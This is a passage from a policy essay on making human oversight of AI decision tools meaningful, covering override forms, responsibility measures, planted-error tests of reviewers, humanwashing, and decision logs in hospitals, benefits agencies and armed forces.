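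In Faas and colleagues' study, participants could reject all the options, but they deliberately did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, and doing so never saved the drone. The results therefore don't show that a veto is useless where refusing is safe, as when a commander declines a strike.

### Making refusal as easy as agreement

The design of a form can also discourage officials from rejecting a tool's recommendations. Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends action on people who may face removal from the country. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and the *Guardian* reported on in November 2024, officials who rejected a recommendation had to tick boxes and write an explanation, while those who accepted one only had to click a button and confirm that other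 Home Office systems were up to date. The government insisted that a human remained responsible for each decision.

If an official has 28.8 seconds per case and needs three minutes to explain why she rejected a recommendation, each rejection takes the time of about six other cases. Sterz and colleagues also expect reporting duties to deter people who doubt that they could justify an override, even though a sense of accountability can make overseers more careful. Such hurdles didn't stop all staff in Allegheny County. They probably matter most when an official has a suspicion but no proof, which is when she should look further. It is not known how many wrong recommendations Home Office staff accepted because of the form.

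Written reasons are worth keeping because overseers also reject good advice, sometimes out of prejudice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist university admissions overseer who overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. Requiring a short reason for both accepting and rejecting advice would be fairer, and the reason should cite at least one piece of evidence other than the score. Where there are too many cases for that, the software could require reasons for a random sample of acceptances. It could also let officials mark a case as uncertain and pass it to a colleague with more time, so that they don't have to choose between agreeing and justifying their disagreement in writing.

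Overseers also need protection after they reject the system's advice. An employer can leave speed and agreement with the system out of appraisals, and judge a refusal on what the overseer knew at the time. Someone without a production target should review disputed refusals. An overseer who rejects everything, or rejects advice only about certain groups, should still have to explain why.

Such protection is hardest to provide in armed forces, where disobeying an order can be an offence. The officers who spoke to +972 said they were essentially asked to treat Lavender's marks as orders. A commander can address this by stating in writing that software output is never an order and that an analyst who cannot confirm a target must leave it off the strike list.

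## Measuring how much the overseer really decides

An employer can give an overseer time, evidence and protection from reprisals and still not know whether she changes any decisions, because the file usually shows only that she signed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure a person's causal responsibility, defined as her share in the final outcome.

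### A share of the uncertainty

Their measure uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Imagine guessing an official's next decision before she makes it. If she approves half of all claims and refuses the other half, guessing is as hard as calling a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. If she approves 90 per cent, a guesser will usually be right, and the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If she approves everything, it is zero. For a yes/no decision in which "yes" has probability *p*, the formula is

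*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

Now let the guesser see the system's output first. If the official nearly always follows it, little uncertainty remains. Call the final action *Z* and the system's output *Y*. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over the possible outputs, is *H*(*Z*|*Y*), and the official's score is

*H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The score is 0 if the output settles what she does, and 1 if the output gives no clue to it.

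Suppose a fraud model outputs "yes" for half of all claims, and the official overrules its "yes" and "no" outputs equally often. Her decisions then also split evenly, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If she overrules the model in 20 per cent of cases, her score is about 0.72. At 5 per cent it is 0.29, and at 1 per cent it is 0.08.

The same departure rate can give a different score if the model flags fewer claims. If it flags only 10 per cent as fraud, an official who departs from it in 5 per cent of cases scores about 0.49. Out of every 100 claims, 14 end as fraud findings, and nearly a third of those come from her, because the model had passed 4.5 of them as clean. But this assumes that she also reviews the claims the model did not flag, and many officials never see those. If she overturns 5 per cent of the flags and all other claims pass without review, her score drops to 0.06. Two agencies could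 therefore both report that their staff override 5 per cent of what they review, even though one scores about eight times as high as the other.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who decides whether to engage. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who has some information of her own and knows how accurate the system is. In their main example, one object in five is a target. The operator's score falls below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when it is three times as good. When the two have similar ability, her score is 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because the system gives her little useful information, and 40 to 60 per cent if both are good.

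The model gives the same score whether the operator must approve each attack or can only cancel it, because the same information passes between her and the system. That result depends on leaving out time, since an operator with ten seconds to cancel is in a much worse position than one whose weapon waits for her approval. The model's main lesson for designers is more robust: an overseer contributes little unless she knows something the system doesn't or is better than it at choosing what to do.

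### Coin-flippers and experts

An overseer who ignores the system's recommendations and decides every case by flipping a coin scores 1, the maximum. One who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0, because its output still determines her decisions.

The measure also undervalues good experts. Suppose a radiologist reads each scan before she looks at the software's mark and never changes her mind afterwards, so switching the software off would change nothing. She and the software are each right in 98 per cent of cases, they make their mistakes independently, and half of the scans show disease. They disagree about 4 per cent of the time, so she scores about 0.24 even though she made every decision herself.

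Douer and Meyer intend the measure to capture only the overseer's unique contribution, so it excludes knowledge that the software duplicates. This makes it useful for deciding whether the overseer's post adds anything. It doesn't establish who made the decisions, because it is based on how often the person and the system agree and doesn't show why they agree. To find out who decided, somebody has to change the system's output and see whether the overseer's decision changes with it.

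### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

People are not perfectly rational, so the two engineers also tested the model in a laboratory. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played the role of a factory inspector. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped, so nobody could sort them perfectly. A red or green square showed how a system had classified the item. Each student sorted 100 items with each of two systems, and the first 50 were for practice.

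For half of the students, the rectangles overlapped so much that they could sort about 69 per cent correctly on their own. The other half could sort about 87 per cent. One of the two systems was also about 69 per cent accurate, and the other about 87 per cent. The engineers compared an ideal inspector's score with the score from the students' actual choices, and asked the students how much they had contributed.

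| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were roughly right except when weaker students used the better system. An ideal inspector in their place would have had a responsibility score of 12 per cent, but these students scored 46 per cent because they overestimated their own ability. They would have done better by copying the system every time. Their extra responsibility therefore came largely from mistakes, and a manager who set staff a high target score would encourage more errors.

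In a second experiment, 30 students with the harder rectangles used two versions of the better system. They scored 43 per cent with the version whose alarm threshold suited their own payoffs, again far above the predicted 12. They scored 85 per cent, against a predicted 73, with the version that caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65 per cent of the good items. People rely less on a system that is set to weigh errors differently from them, so whoever sets the alarm threshold also affects how much the overseer decides.

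Across the six groups in the two experiments, the average measured score correlated at 0.98 with the prediction and 0.94 with felt responsibility. These correlations rest on only six averages, which reveal little about individuals. The students' sense of responsibility also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. Most were engineering undergraduates who learned after every item whether they had been right, which officials and commanders seldom do.

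The engineers then applied the measure at a cheese factory in Israel, in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019). When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. The sensors give about one false alert a month across 30 tanks, so 99.975 per cent of alerts are correct. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels, and walking over to check costs 750 shekels in lost production. Following the alert is cheaper on average, even when the operator thinks there is milk left. An operator who always chooses the cheaper option therefore follows every alert and scores zero on the measure.

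Five employees then judged an imaginary case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the case had little responsibility. The other four, including the chief financial officer, held the operator fully responsible.

Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but they look like a small moral crumple zone. Still, the managers had a point. A score of zero describes the best policy for a typical alert, and this alert was not typical, because in the story the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier and a full tank lasts about four hours. The calculation also allows only two options, flushing the tank or walking over to it, and leaves out a quick call to the supervisor.

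### From an average to a single decision

A patient who sues or a family that appeals is complaining about one decision, but entropy requires a pattern over many cases. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two other measures for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew.

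In their example, one case in five is a real signal, such as a tumour or a fraud. The system raises an alarm, which on its own would make the chance of a signal 72 per cent. The operator's own observation would, on its own, make it 1 per cent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 per cent, much closer to her figure than to the system's, and the formula attributes 79 per cent of the information to her. She rejects the alarm, but the signal turns out to be real.

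To judge whether she acted reasonably, Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to a correct decision, −10 to a false alarm and −20 to a miss. Rejecting the alarm scored 7.6 points on average and accepting it −8.4, so her decision gets the highest reasonableness score, 1, although it was wrong. This is a good way to correct for hindsight, because eight in every hundred such decisions will be wrong even if every operator makes the best choice.

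The marks below 1 are less trustworthy because they depend on arbitrary units. The formula is *e*<sup>*U*−*U*\*</sup>, where *U* is the expected value of the chosen action and *U*\* that of the best one. Accepting the alarm gets *e*<sup>−16</sup>, which is practically zero. Dividing all the points by 100 would leave the preferences unchanged but raise that mark to 0.85. The formula can identify the best action, but it cannot measure how bad another action was unless someone first justifies the scale. Using it also requires putting a number on harms such as a missed tumour or a dead civilian.

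None of these measures can establish who deserves blame. A low average score over several months is good evidence that an overseer had little influence in practice, and a tribunal should then be reluctant to treat her signature as the cause of a harm. But an official who has plenty of time and accepts everything out of laziness scores zero, as does one who has only a second per case. A low score is therefore a reason for a tribunal to investigate what the overseer could have done, using other evidence.

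### Override rates and planted errors

A simpler figure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the overseer departs from the system's output. It is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because it includes both correct and mistaken overrides. Suppose a system is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases. One official catches 24 of the errors and wrongly rejects 10 correct outputs, for 34 overrides in total. A colleague who overrides 34 cases at random will catch perhaps one or two errors. Both have an override rate of 3.4 per cent.

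Checking whether the overrides were right shows the difference between the two officials, since 71 per cent of the first official's overrides were justified, compared with about 4 per cent of the second's. But it does not reveal the 16 errors that the first official let through. A second reviewer could re-examine a random sample of the cases she accepted, but a sample of 100 would contain only one or two errors.

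Planting errors avoids this problem. The tester takes cases where the AI's output is known to be wrong, mixes them into the overseer's ordinary work without telling her which they are, and counts how many she catches. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

The number of planted errors depends on how precise the answer must be. For a catch rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, at 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs about

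*n* = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*<sup>2</sup>

If the true catch rate is 60 per cent, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 93, planted errors. Halving the margin to 5 points takes 369. Ten errors per person leave a margin of 30 points, which is too wide to compare colleagues. Pooling a team's results requires fewer planted errors per person, but the average can hide someone who catches nothing.

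A much smaller test can still show that an overseer is rubber-stamping decisions. An overseer who catches 60 per cent of errors would miss five in a row only about once in a hundred tries. If she misses all five, that is strong evidence that she catches fewer than 60 per cent.

The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because an absurd output is easy to spot. The tester must also count how many correct outputs the overseer rejects, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Planted errors should be rare, or the overseer will become more suspicious than usual. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, a test with 93 planted errors requires 4,650 cases.

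Gaube and colleagues set out three standards for oversight. The lowest is taking over when the system fails, the next is catching its errors, and the highest, which they call synergy, is that the person and the system together outperform either alone. To test for synergy, an organisation also has to run the system and the overseer separately on the same cases. The weaker students with the better system would have failed this test.

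### Could a hospital, an agency and a combat unit run the test?

There appears to be no published account of a hospital, benefits agency or combat unit that routinely plants errors to test the people who oversee its AI. All three could run some version of this test, though the loss of realism would differ in each setting.

To test radiologists with false "clear" marks, a hospital could use old scans for which a biopsy has since settled the diagnosis. It should never put a false mark on a current patient's scan. The test scans would carry invented names, and the software would withdraw each one as soon as the radiologist signs, before any report goes out. Reading 93 of these scans at ten minutes each takes 15 and a half hours of a specialist's time. If one in every 50 scans is a test, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would need 93 working days to see them all. A department could divide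 the test scans among its radiologists and get a result within weeks, but only for the department as a whole.

The test is easier for a benefits agency. At five minutes a case, the 93 planted files add less than eight hours of work. If one case in 50 is planted, an official who reviews 96 cases in an eight-hour shift would need about ten working weeks to see them all, but ten officials could share them and finish in about a week. The right answer is also clear from the statute in simple cases, such as when a model used last year's income. It is less clear when the decision depends on judgement, such as whether a couple live together. The best officials may be the hardest to test, because they telephone the family, and the families in planted files are invented. The agency would need someone to answer those calls, or would have to count the attempt to call as a catch.

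A combat unit cannot add a false target to a live list, because someone could be killed if reviewers missed it. It could run the test in an exercise instead, using recorded intelligence and the workload its analysts face in war. At 20 seconds a target, 4,650 targets take about 26 hours. But intelligence staff may never have established who in the recordings was a militant. Analysts in an exercise also know that nobody will die and probably suspect a test, so they are likely to catch more false targets than they would in combat. A unit that fails the exercise should not rely on its reviewers, but a pass is only weak evidence that they would perform well in combat.

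### Evidence before deployment

Governments seldom ask for results of this kind. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern controversial American risk scores for criminal defendants or child welfare. Only seven require the human input to be "meaningful", and none defines that term precisely.

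Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart. Second, as a result, promising oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to front-line staff. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, acknowledged that a risk score called COMPAS was imperfect but allowed judges to use it in sentencing, reasoning that they would exercise discretion. Allegheny County defended its child-welfare score partly by pointing to its workers' willingness to exercise their own discretion.

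A study later gave the county some support by finding that its staff did catch many wrong scores, an exception Green acknowledges. Much of the research suggesting that people cannot oversee algorithms comes from laboratory studies, so the claim is too strong as a general rule. But the county's experience also supports Green's proposal, because it took a study to learn whether the staff were catching errors.

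Under the proposal, before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without democratic approval. The proposal bars any algorithm that violates basic rights, even if a person checks every output. It also bars any algorithm without enough evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions.

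An obvious objection to testing whether oversight works is that it is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that the tests take people trained in experimental methods, and that one study is often not enough. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether an agency must test again after each software update or change of staff. A small town that buys a housing-benefit tool does not have the staff or money for repeated studies.

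Delaying a tool to test it can also do harm. Officials without software make mistakes too, and nobody demands proof that they work well before letting them decide. If a tool would cut wrong refusals by a third, a year of testing means a year of wrongly refusing families whom the tool would have helped. That is a good reason to compare officials using the tool with officials working alone, rather than with perfection. The harm of delay is a weaker reason to skip testing, since without a test nobody knows whether the tool reduces wrong refusals or adds to them.

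The burden can also be smaller than it sounds. A maker could run the large study once and share it with every town that buys the tool. Each town could then plant a few errors to see whether its own staff accept the tool's output without checking it. Public approval is harder to scale down, and Green's proposal would be slow if every minor tool needed it. The proposal makes most sense for decisions that can make people lose their income, their children or their liberty.

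### Ticked boxes and "humanwashing"

Compliance checks currently test mostly whether controls exist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to verification methods. For human oversight, these include assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, and whether the organisation has defined and documented its oversight arrangements. An agency can pass both checks even if its reviewer has never caught an error.

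Langer and colleagues describe a range of ways to test oversight, from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether someone has made the overseer aware of automation bias, which a single training slide would satisfy. An experiment measures what the overseer does, but some requirements have no agreed right answer to measure against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. But a checklist can give clear results even when the oversight is bad. Where there is a right answer, a better first step would be to plant a few errors and see whether the overseer catches them. The checklist could cover the other requirements.

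The lack of tests leaves room for humanwashing, which Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare to greenwashing in *Humanwashing*. A company advertises a "human in the loop" to distract from what it does, much as a company that greenwashes advertises its concern for the environment. Wilson and colleagues trace part of the temptation to law. The EU's proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a reason to mention a person and say no more. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that American policymakers are quickly making a human in the loop their default safeguard for AI in government.

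Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the person is supposed to have on the decision and whether there is evidence of that effect. If no effect is evident, they call the oversight probable humanwashing. In support, they cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. That comparison is demanding, because a team that falls short of it may still do better than the person did without AI.

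The accusation is also too hasty if it implies dishonesty. A hospital that sincerely trusts its radiologists but has never tested them is careless, not deceptive. An accusation of dishonesty fits better when an organisation has seen poor results, or has refused to collect any, and still cites its reviewers as a safeguard. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. That would be harder if it had written down, before launch, what share of errors it expected its overseers to catch and how it would test this.

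## Keeping records that show who decided what

A tribunal or inquiry usually examines a decision months or years later. By then the official may have forgotten the case and the maker may have replaced the model, so the tribunal or inquiry depends on records made at the time. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) starts from much the same idea of accountability as Bovens and works out what records that idea requires.

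Records must describe what the system actually did, and nobody should be able to alter them before the review. The reviewing body and anyone who relies on its judgement must also be able to see that both conditions are met. Kroll gives the example of a computerised lottery. Its rules are completely transparent, but the operator could run a correct program a million times in private and publish the draw that a friend won. A hospital that can quietly edit or replace a risk score after a death has the same opportunity.

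Cryptography can make such changes detectable. A program computes a short fingerprint of each entry and stores it in the next one, so anyone who edits an old entry has to recompute every later fingerprint to hide the edit. An outside body with a copy of the latest fingerprint would notice the change. This method can't detect an entry that was false when the program wrote it.

No log can hold everything, and Kroll points out that nobody asks a human official for a record of her brain activity. He recommends deciding first what oversight is needed and then which records would support it. Programmers tend instead to log what helps them fix faults, and investigators have to rely on those records.

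### One entry from an intensive care unit

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record with one entry for each time a model runs. Each entry has nine fields: a header with the time and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's internal workings, the output, the outcome and any feedback.

One of their four trials was in the intensive care unit of Bern's University Hospital, where a system called BEACON predicts circulatory and respiratory failure and updates its scores every five minutes. The log showed that the model dangerously underestimated risk in patients without a recent test for lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when circulation is failing. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less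 than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors test the patients they are worried about, so it treated the lack of a recent test as a sign of lower risk.

Suppose another hospital uses a system with this fault. A doctor checks a patient at ten past three in the morning, sees a low score and orders no blood test. Four hours later the patient's circulation fails. A useful entry for this case might read as follows:

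| Part of the entry | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and patient | 03:10, patient 4471 | Which decision is this? |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, alarm at 30% risk | Was this the system the hospital had tested? |
| Inputs | Blood pressure, one minute old; normal lactate, 22 hours 40 minutes old | Did the system have the relevant facts? |
| Output | 1% risk, no alarm | What did the system tell the doctor? |
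| Display and viewing time | "1%" in green, without the age of the lactate test; open for six seconds | What could she have noticed? |
| Decision and reasons | No new test; "low risk, pressure stable" | Who decided, and on what grounds? |
| Working conditions | One doctor for 18 patients | Could she have done more? |
| Authorisation | Head of intensive care, after a two-month trial | Who accepted the risk of using the system here? |
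| Outcome | Circulatory failure at 07:20 | What harm followed? |

Anyone who saw only the output, the decision and the outcome would conclude that the doctor had trusted a low score and skipped a cheap test. The age of the lactate result explains why the score was low. The display field shows that she could not see that age on the summary screen, which makes the screen's designers partly responsible. If the screen had shown the age in red, she would bear more of the responsibility. The authorisation field links to the trial report. If that report mentioned the fault, the head of intensive care has to explain why the unit went ahead without a warning on the screen.

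MedLog has no field for who authorised the AI's use. It can store traces of what clinicians did in the patient's record after seeing an output, but has no separate field for how long they looked at it. It records the names of human users only where possible. Noori and colleagues note that attributing a decision to one clinician is harder on a hospital ward, where teams share the work, than in an outpatient clinic. The user field may contain the name of whoever was logged in rather than whoever made the decision.

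An investigator could also rerun version 4.2 with several possible lactate values for 03:10, since nobody took blood then. If even a very high value produced no alarm, old data would not be the only fault. The log would need to include every question and answer, in order, for the longer exchanges that Chiodo and colleagues think blur responsibility.

The system failed here by not sounding an alarm, so the log has to include the runs that raised no alarm. The Bern log did, with 223,840 entries for 212 patients, or more than 1,000 each. In another of the trials, in Vietnam, a model for tetanus patients generated an entry only when its estimated probability of severe disease was above 50 per cent. That is enough for studying false alarms, but a deterioration that the model missed would leave no entry.

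Changes to a system's settings need their own entries in the record. In Bern, 16.5 per cent of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the team stopped sending first-hour alarms to physicians. This was sensible, but if a patient's circulation fails 40 minutes after admission, the family will want to know who made that change.

### Decisions made before the system runs

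People make some of the most important choices long before any patient or claimant appears. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself after its software converted a number to a format too small to hold it. Engineers had left that conversion unprotected to save computing resources on the Ariane 4, and the Ariane 5 project reused the code without checking whether that choice still made sense. Kroll recounts that no individual or team was held directly responsible. A perfect log of the flight would have shown the failed conversion but not who had decided to reuse the code.

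Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, extend the record to cover such choices. They borrow their approach from English administrative law, in which judges generally examine how an official reached a decision and leave its merits alone. Did she consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant? Did she decide for herself, or hand the decision to someone else? A court can answer many such questions about an AI-assisted decision without understanding the inside of the model. Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if its records make this possible at four stages:

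- Commissioning: why the organisation wanted the system, what its impact assessment found, and what it agreed with the supplier.
- Model building: where the data came from, what the developers chose to measure, which models they tried, and how they tested them.
- Decision-making: how the organisation set up the system and trained its staff, what went in and came out, what the person did, and what followed.
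- Investigation: who audited the process, what they found, what changed, and what outsiders were told.

In the Dutch benefits scandal, a log of individual refusals could have shown that a family's citizenship raised its score. Investigators would have needed records from the first two stages to find out who had chosen citizenship as an indicator and whether anyone had objected.

Many of those records belong to the system's supplier. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy because a third party owned the system. An agency therefore needs a contractual right to inspect the supplier's records, which is much easier to get before it has paid. Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the manual. For example, the logged review time might be twelve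 seconds when the manual specifies five minutes.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever holds the organisation to account. They do not want organisations to record everything, because the volume can overwhelm investigators and the data can expose vulnerable people. But the organisation that may later be blamed decides what is proportionate, so a regulator or auditor should at least set a minimum.

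### What hospitals record, and what makers may stop disclosing

American hospitals must already be able to track activity in systems that hold electronic patient records, and lawyers use these audit trails in negligence cases. Noori and colleagues point out that the trails do not capture the use of AI models. In the invented case, an ordinary trail would show that the doctor opened the chart at 03:10 but not which score she saw.

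Incident reports can add an account of how a harm happened. Staff file them with the hospital, and medical device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. But these reports depend on someone suspecting the software, and people rarely report that an alarm did not sound unless they know it should have.

Records of how developers built their tools are about to become scarcer in the United States. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the record systems that nearly all American hospitals use. Its rules have required developers that supply predictive tools with certified systems to provide "source attributes", often called a model card, explaining how they built and tested each tool and how clinicians should use it. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians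 to tell their managers and suppliers "show me the source attributes!"

Less than two years later, ONC dropped the requirement. Its final rule of 28 October 2026 removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools from 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC cited developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. When it proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness (Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*).

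TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement. Others warned that hospitals would have to check products themselves and negotiate for what the rules used to guarantee. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their contracts and says ONC expects developers to invest their savings rather than cut prices.

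ONC has a point, because a disclosure that nobody reads costs money and protects no one. But low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the information was useless, since it is more useful to the committee deciding whether to buy a tool and to an investigator after something goes wrong. Large hospitals can probably still get it by requiring it in their contracts, but small rural hospitals have less bargaining power.

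### Reasons, registers and impact assessments

Public agencies often have to explain a decision to the person it affects, while rules for hospital software rarely require this. The duty varies by country. Cobbe and colleagues note that English administrative law has no general duty to give reasons, although withholding them can be unlawful. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials who end a person's welfare payments must state their reasons and the evidence they relied on. French law goes further for algorithms by requiring an agency to disclose, on request, how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about someone, which data it used, and how it weighted those data in that person's case.

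A refusal letter may give income above the limit as the reason even though the official looked only at a fraud score and the software filled in the text. If the system logs when officials open documents, a tribunal can check whether she opened the payslips before she signed.

Algorithm registers describe tools rather than individual decisions. The Netherlands publishes a national register, and since 2024 Britain has required central government departments to publish standard descriptions of certain algorithmic tools. An entry typically covers a tool's purpose, its data and how people oversee it. A family's lawyer can learn from it that a fraud model exists and which office runs it, but not what the model produced in the family's case. Agencies could cheaply link the register to their decision logs by printing the register entry and the log number on every decision letter.

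Canada requires federal agencies to create a record before they launch a system. They answer a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the system's purpose, data and likely effects, and publish the results. The score determines which of the four levels in the country's directive applies to the system. Agencies also score their own safeguards, and a high enough safeguard score reduces the impact score by 15 per cent. A system that starts at 55 per cent can drop from level three to level two, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. An agency that overstates its safeguards could therefore avoid that requirement, which is one of the most important safeguards, though publication gives outsiders a chance to object. The directive also tells agencies that license proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, which would have helped the Australian tenant.

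### Six months of logs in Europe

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic event logging. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must cover the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The log of a benefits system might therefore meet the article's requirements without naming the official who reviewed a case.

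Article 19 requires makers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 does the same for the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months can be too short for an appeal or a lawsuit. The patient whose vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover won his appeal seven months after the test. In England, people generally have three years to sue over an injury, often counted from when they learn of it. Under Article 18, makers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so a court could have a full description of the design after the logs of the disputed decision have been deleted.

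Keeping everything for longer would conflict with data protection law, which limits how long organisations may hold personal data. A better rule would be to keep each entry until the deadline for an appeal or claim has passed, and to suspend its deletion as soon as somebody complains. Hospitals and agencies can arrange this before the postponed rules apply. The Act will not require armed forces to keep these records.

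### Strikes that leave no record of AI

Armed forces record a great deal about a strike, including video, messages, intelligence reports and legal advice. Most of it is classified, so bereaved families and their lawyers seldom see it. Units also hold after-action reviews to compare the plan with what happened and work out why. These reviews are mainly meant to help units do better next time, and people may answer less honestly if they expect to be punished.

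A military may itself be unable to tell whether AI was used in a strike, which secrecy does not explain. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says that when the US military was pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. Hehir campaigns for limits on military AI, but witnesses described a similar problem to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, in September 2026, Military Times reported. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether AI helped select a school in Minab, Iran, where a missile killed at least 168 people, and the Pentagon had still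 not released its findings.

Federal law requires the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties each year, but the report need not mention AI. Klasing proposed that it also cover AI's role. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called for data from operations and after-action reviews that check whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation.

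Chapa's warning applies to the reasoning inside a model. It is much easier to record which version of which system first listed a building, and which analyst then checked it. The target file could name the system behind each piece of evidence. A yes-or-no box for AI would be too crude, because translating an intercepted call, flagging a satellite image and ranking a target carry different risks. Even if the file stayed classified, the armed force's own investigators could use it to answer Klasing's question.

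### Records need readers

Kroll warns that records do little for accountability if people ignore them or fail to act on them. The American military's recent work on civilian harm shows how this can happen. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce such harm, which included a centre for analysis and training that federal law requires it to operate. In May 2026 the department's inspector general reported that staff had left or been reassigned, funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Adding a field for AI to such a platform would achieve little if nobody maintained the database or met to discuss the results.

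The Bern case shows what people can learn by analysing a log. BEACON's developers had suspected that the timing of blood tests might distort its scores, but an earlier test found only a minor effect. That test left out moments when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, and old data distort the scores most at those moments. Researchers found the larger effect in the log because they had the time and skill to analyse more than 200,000 entries, whereas an ordinary hospital might have stored the same entries without learning anything from them.

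An organisation designing a log should therefore also plan who will read it. Before launch, it can name who will examine the entries, how many hours they will have, which patterns they will look for, and who must respond when they find one. At least one reader should be able to act without permission from the managers who chose the system. In a benefits agency, this could be an external auditor. Armed forces have inspectors general, but they can usually only recommend changes, so a legislature has to ask what happened to those recommendations.

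### What logs can do to staff

A log can show that an official had too little time, but managers can also use it to push her to work faster. They can rank staff by viewing times and override rates, much as Cigna gave its doctors scorecards. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that their records contain traces of clinicians' behaviour and call for access controls and clear rules on who may read the details. Staff who expect to be watched may also leave a file open to make their viewing time look longer, or write reasons meant mainly to protect themselves.

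Limiting who can see which entries would reduce this risk. Managers could receive figures for a whole team, with access to a named person's entries allowed only after a complaint, an incident or a sign of serious misconduct. The log should also record each time someone views it, as Cobbe and colleagues recommend. American law already keeps some hospital safety reports out of lawsuits so that staff will report problems candidly. Extending that protection to the log would go too far, since an injured patient may have no other evidence.

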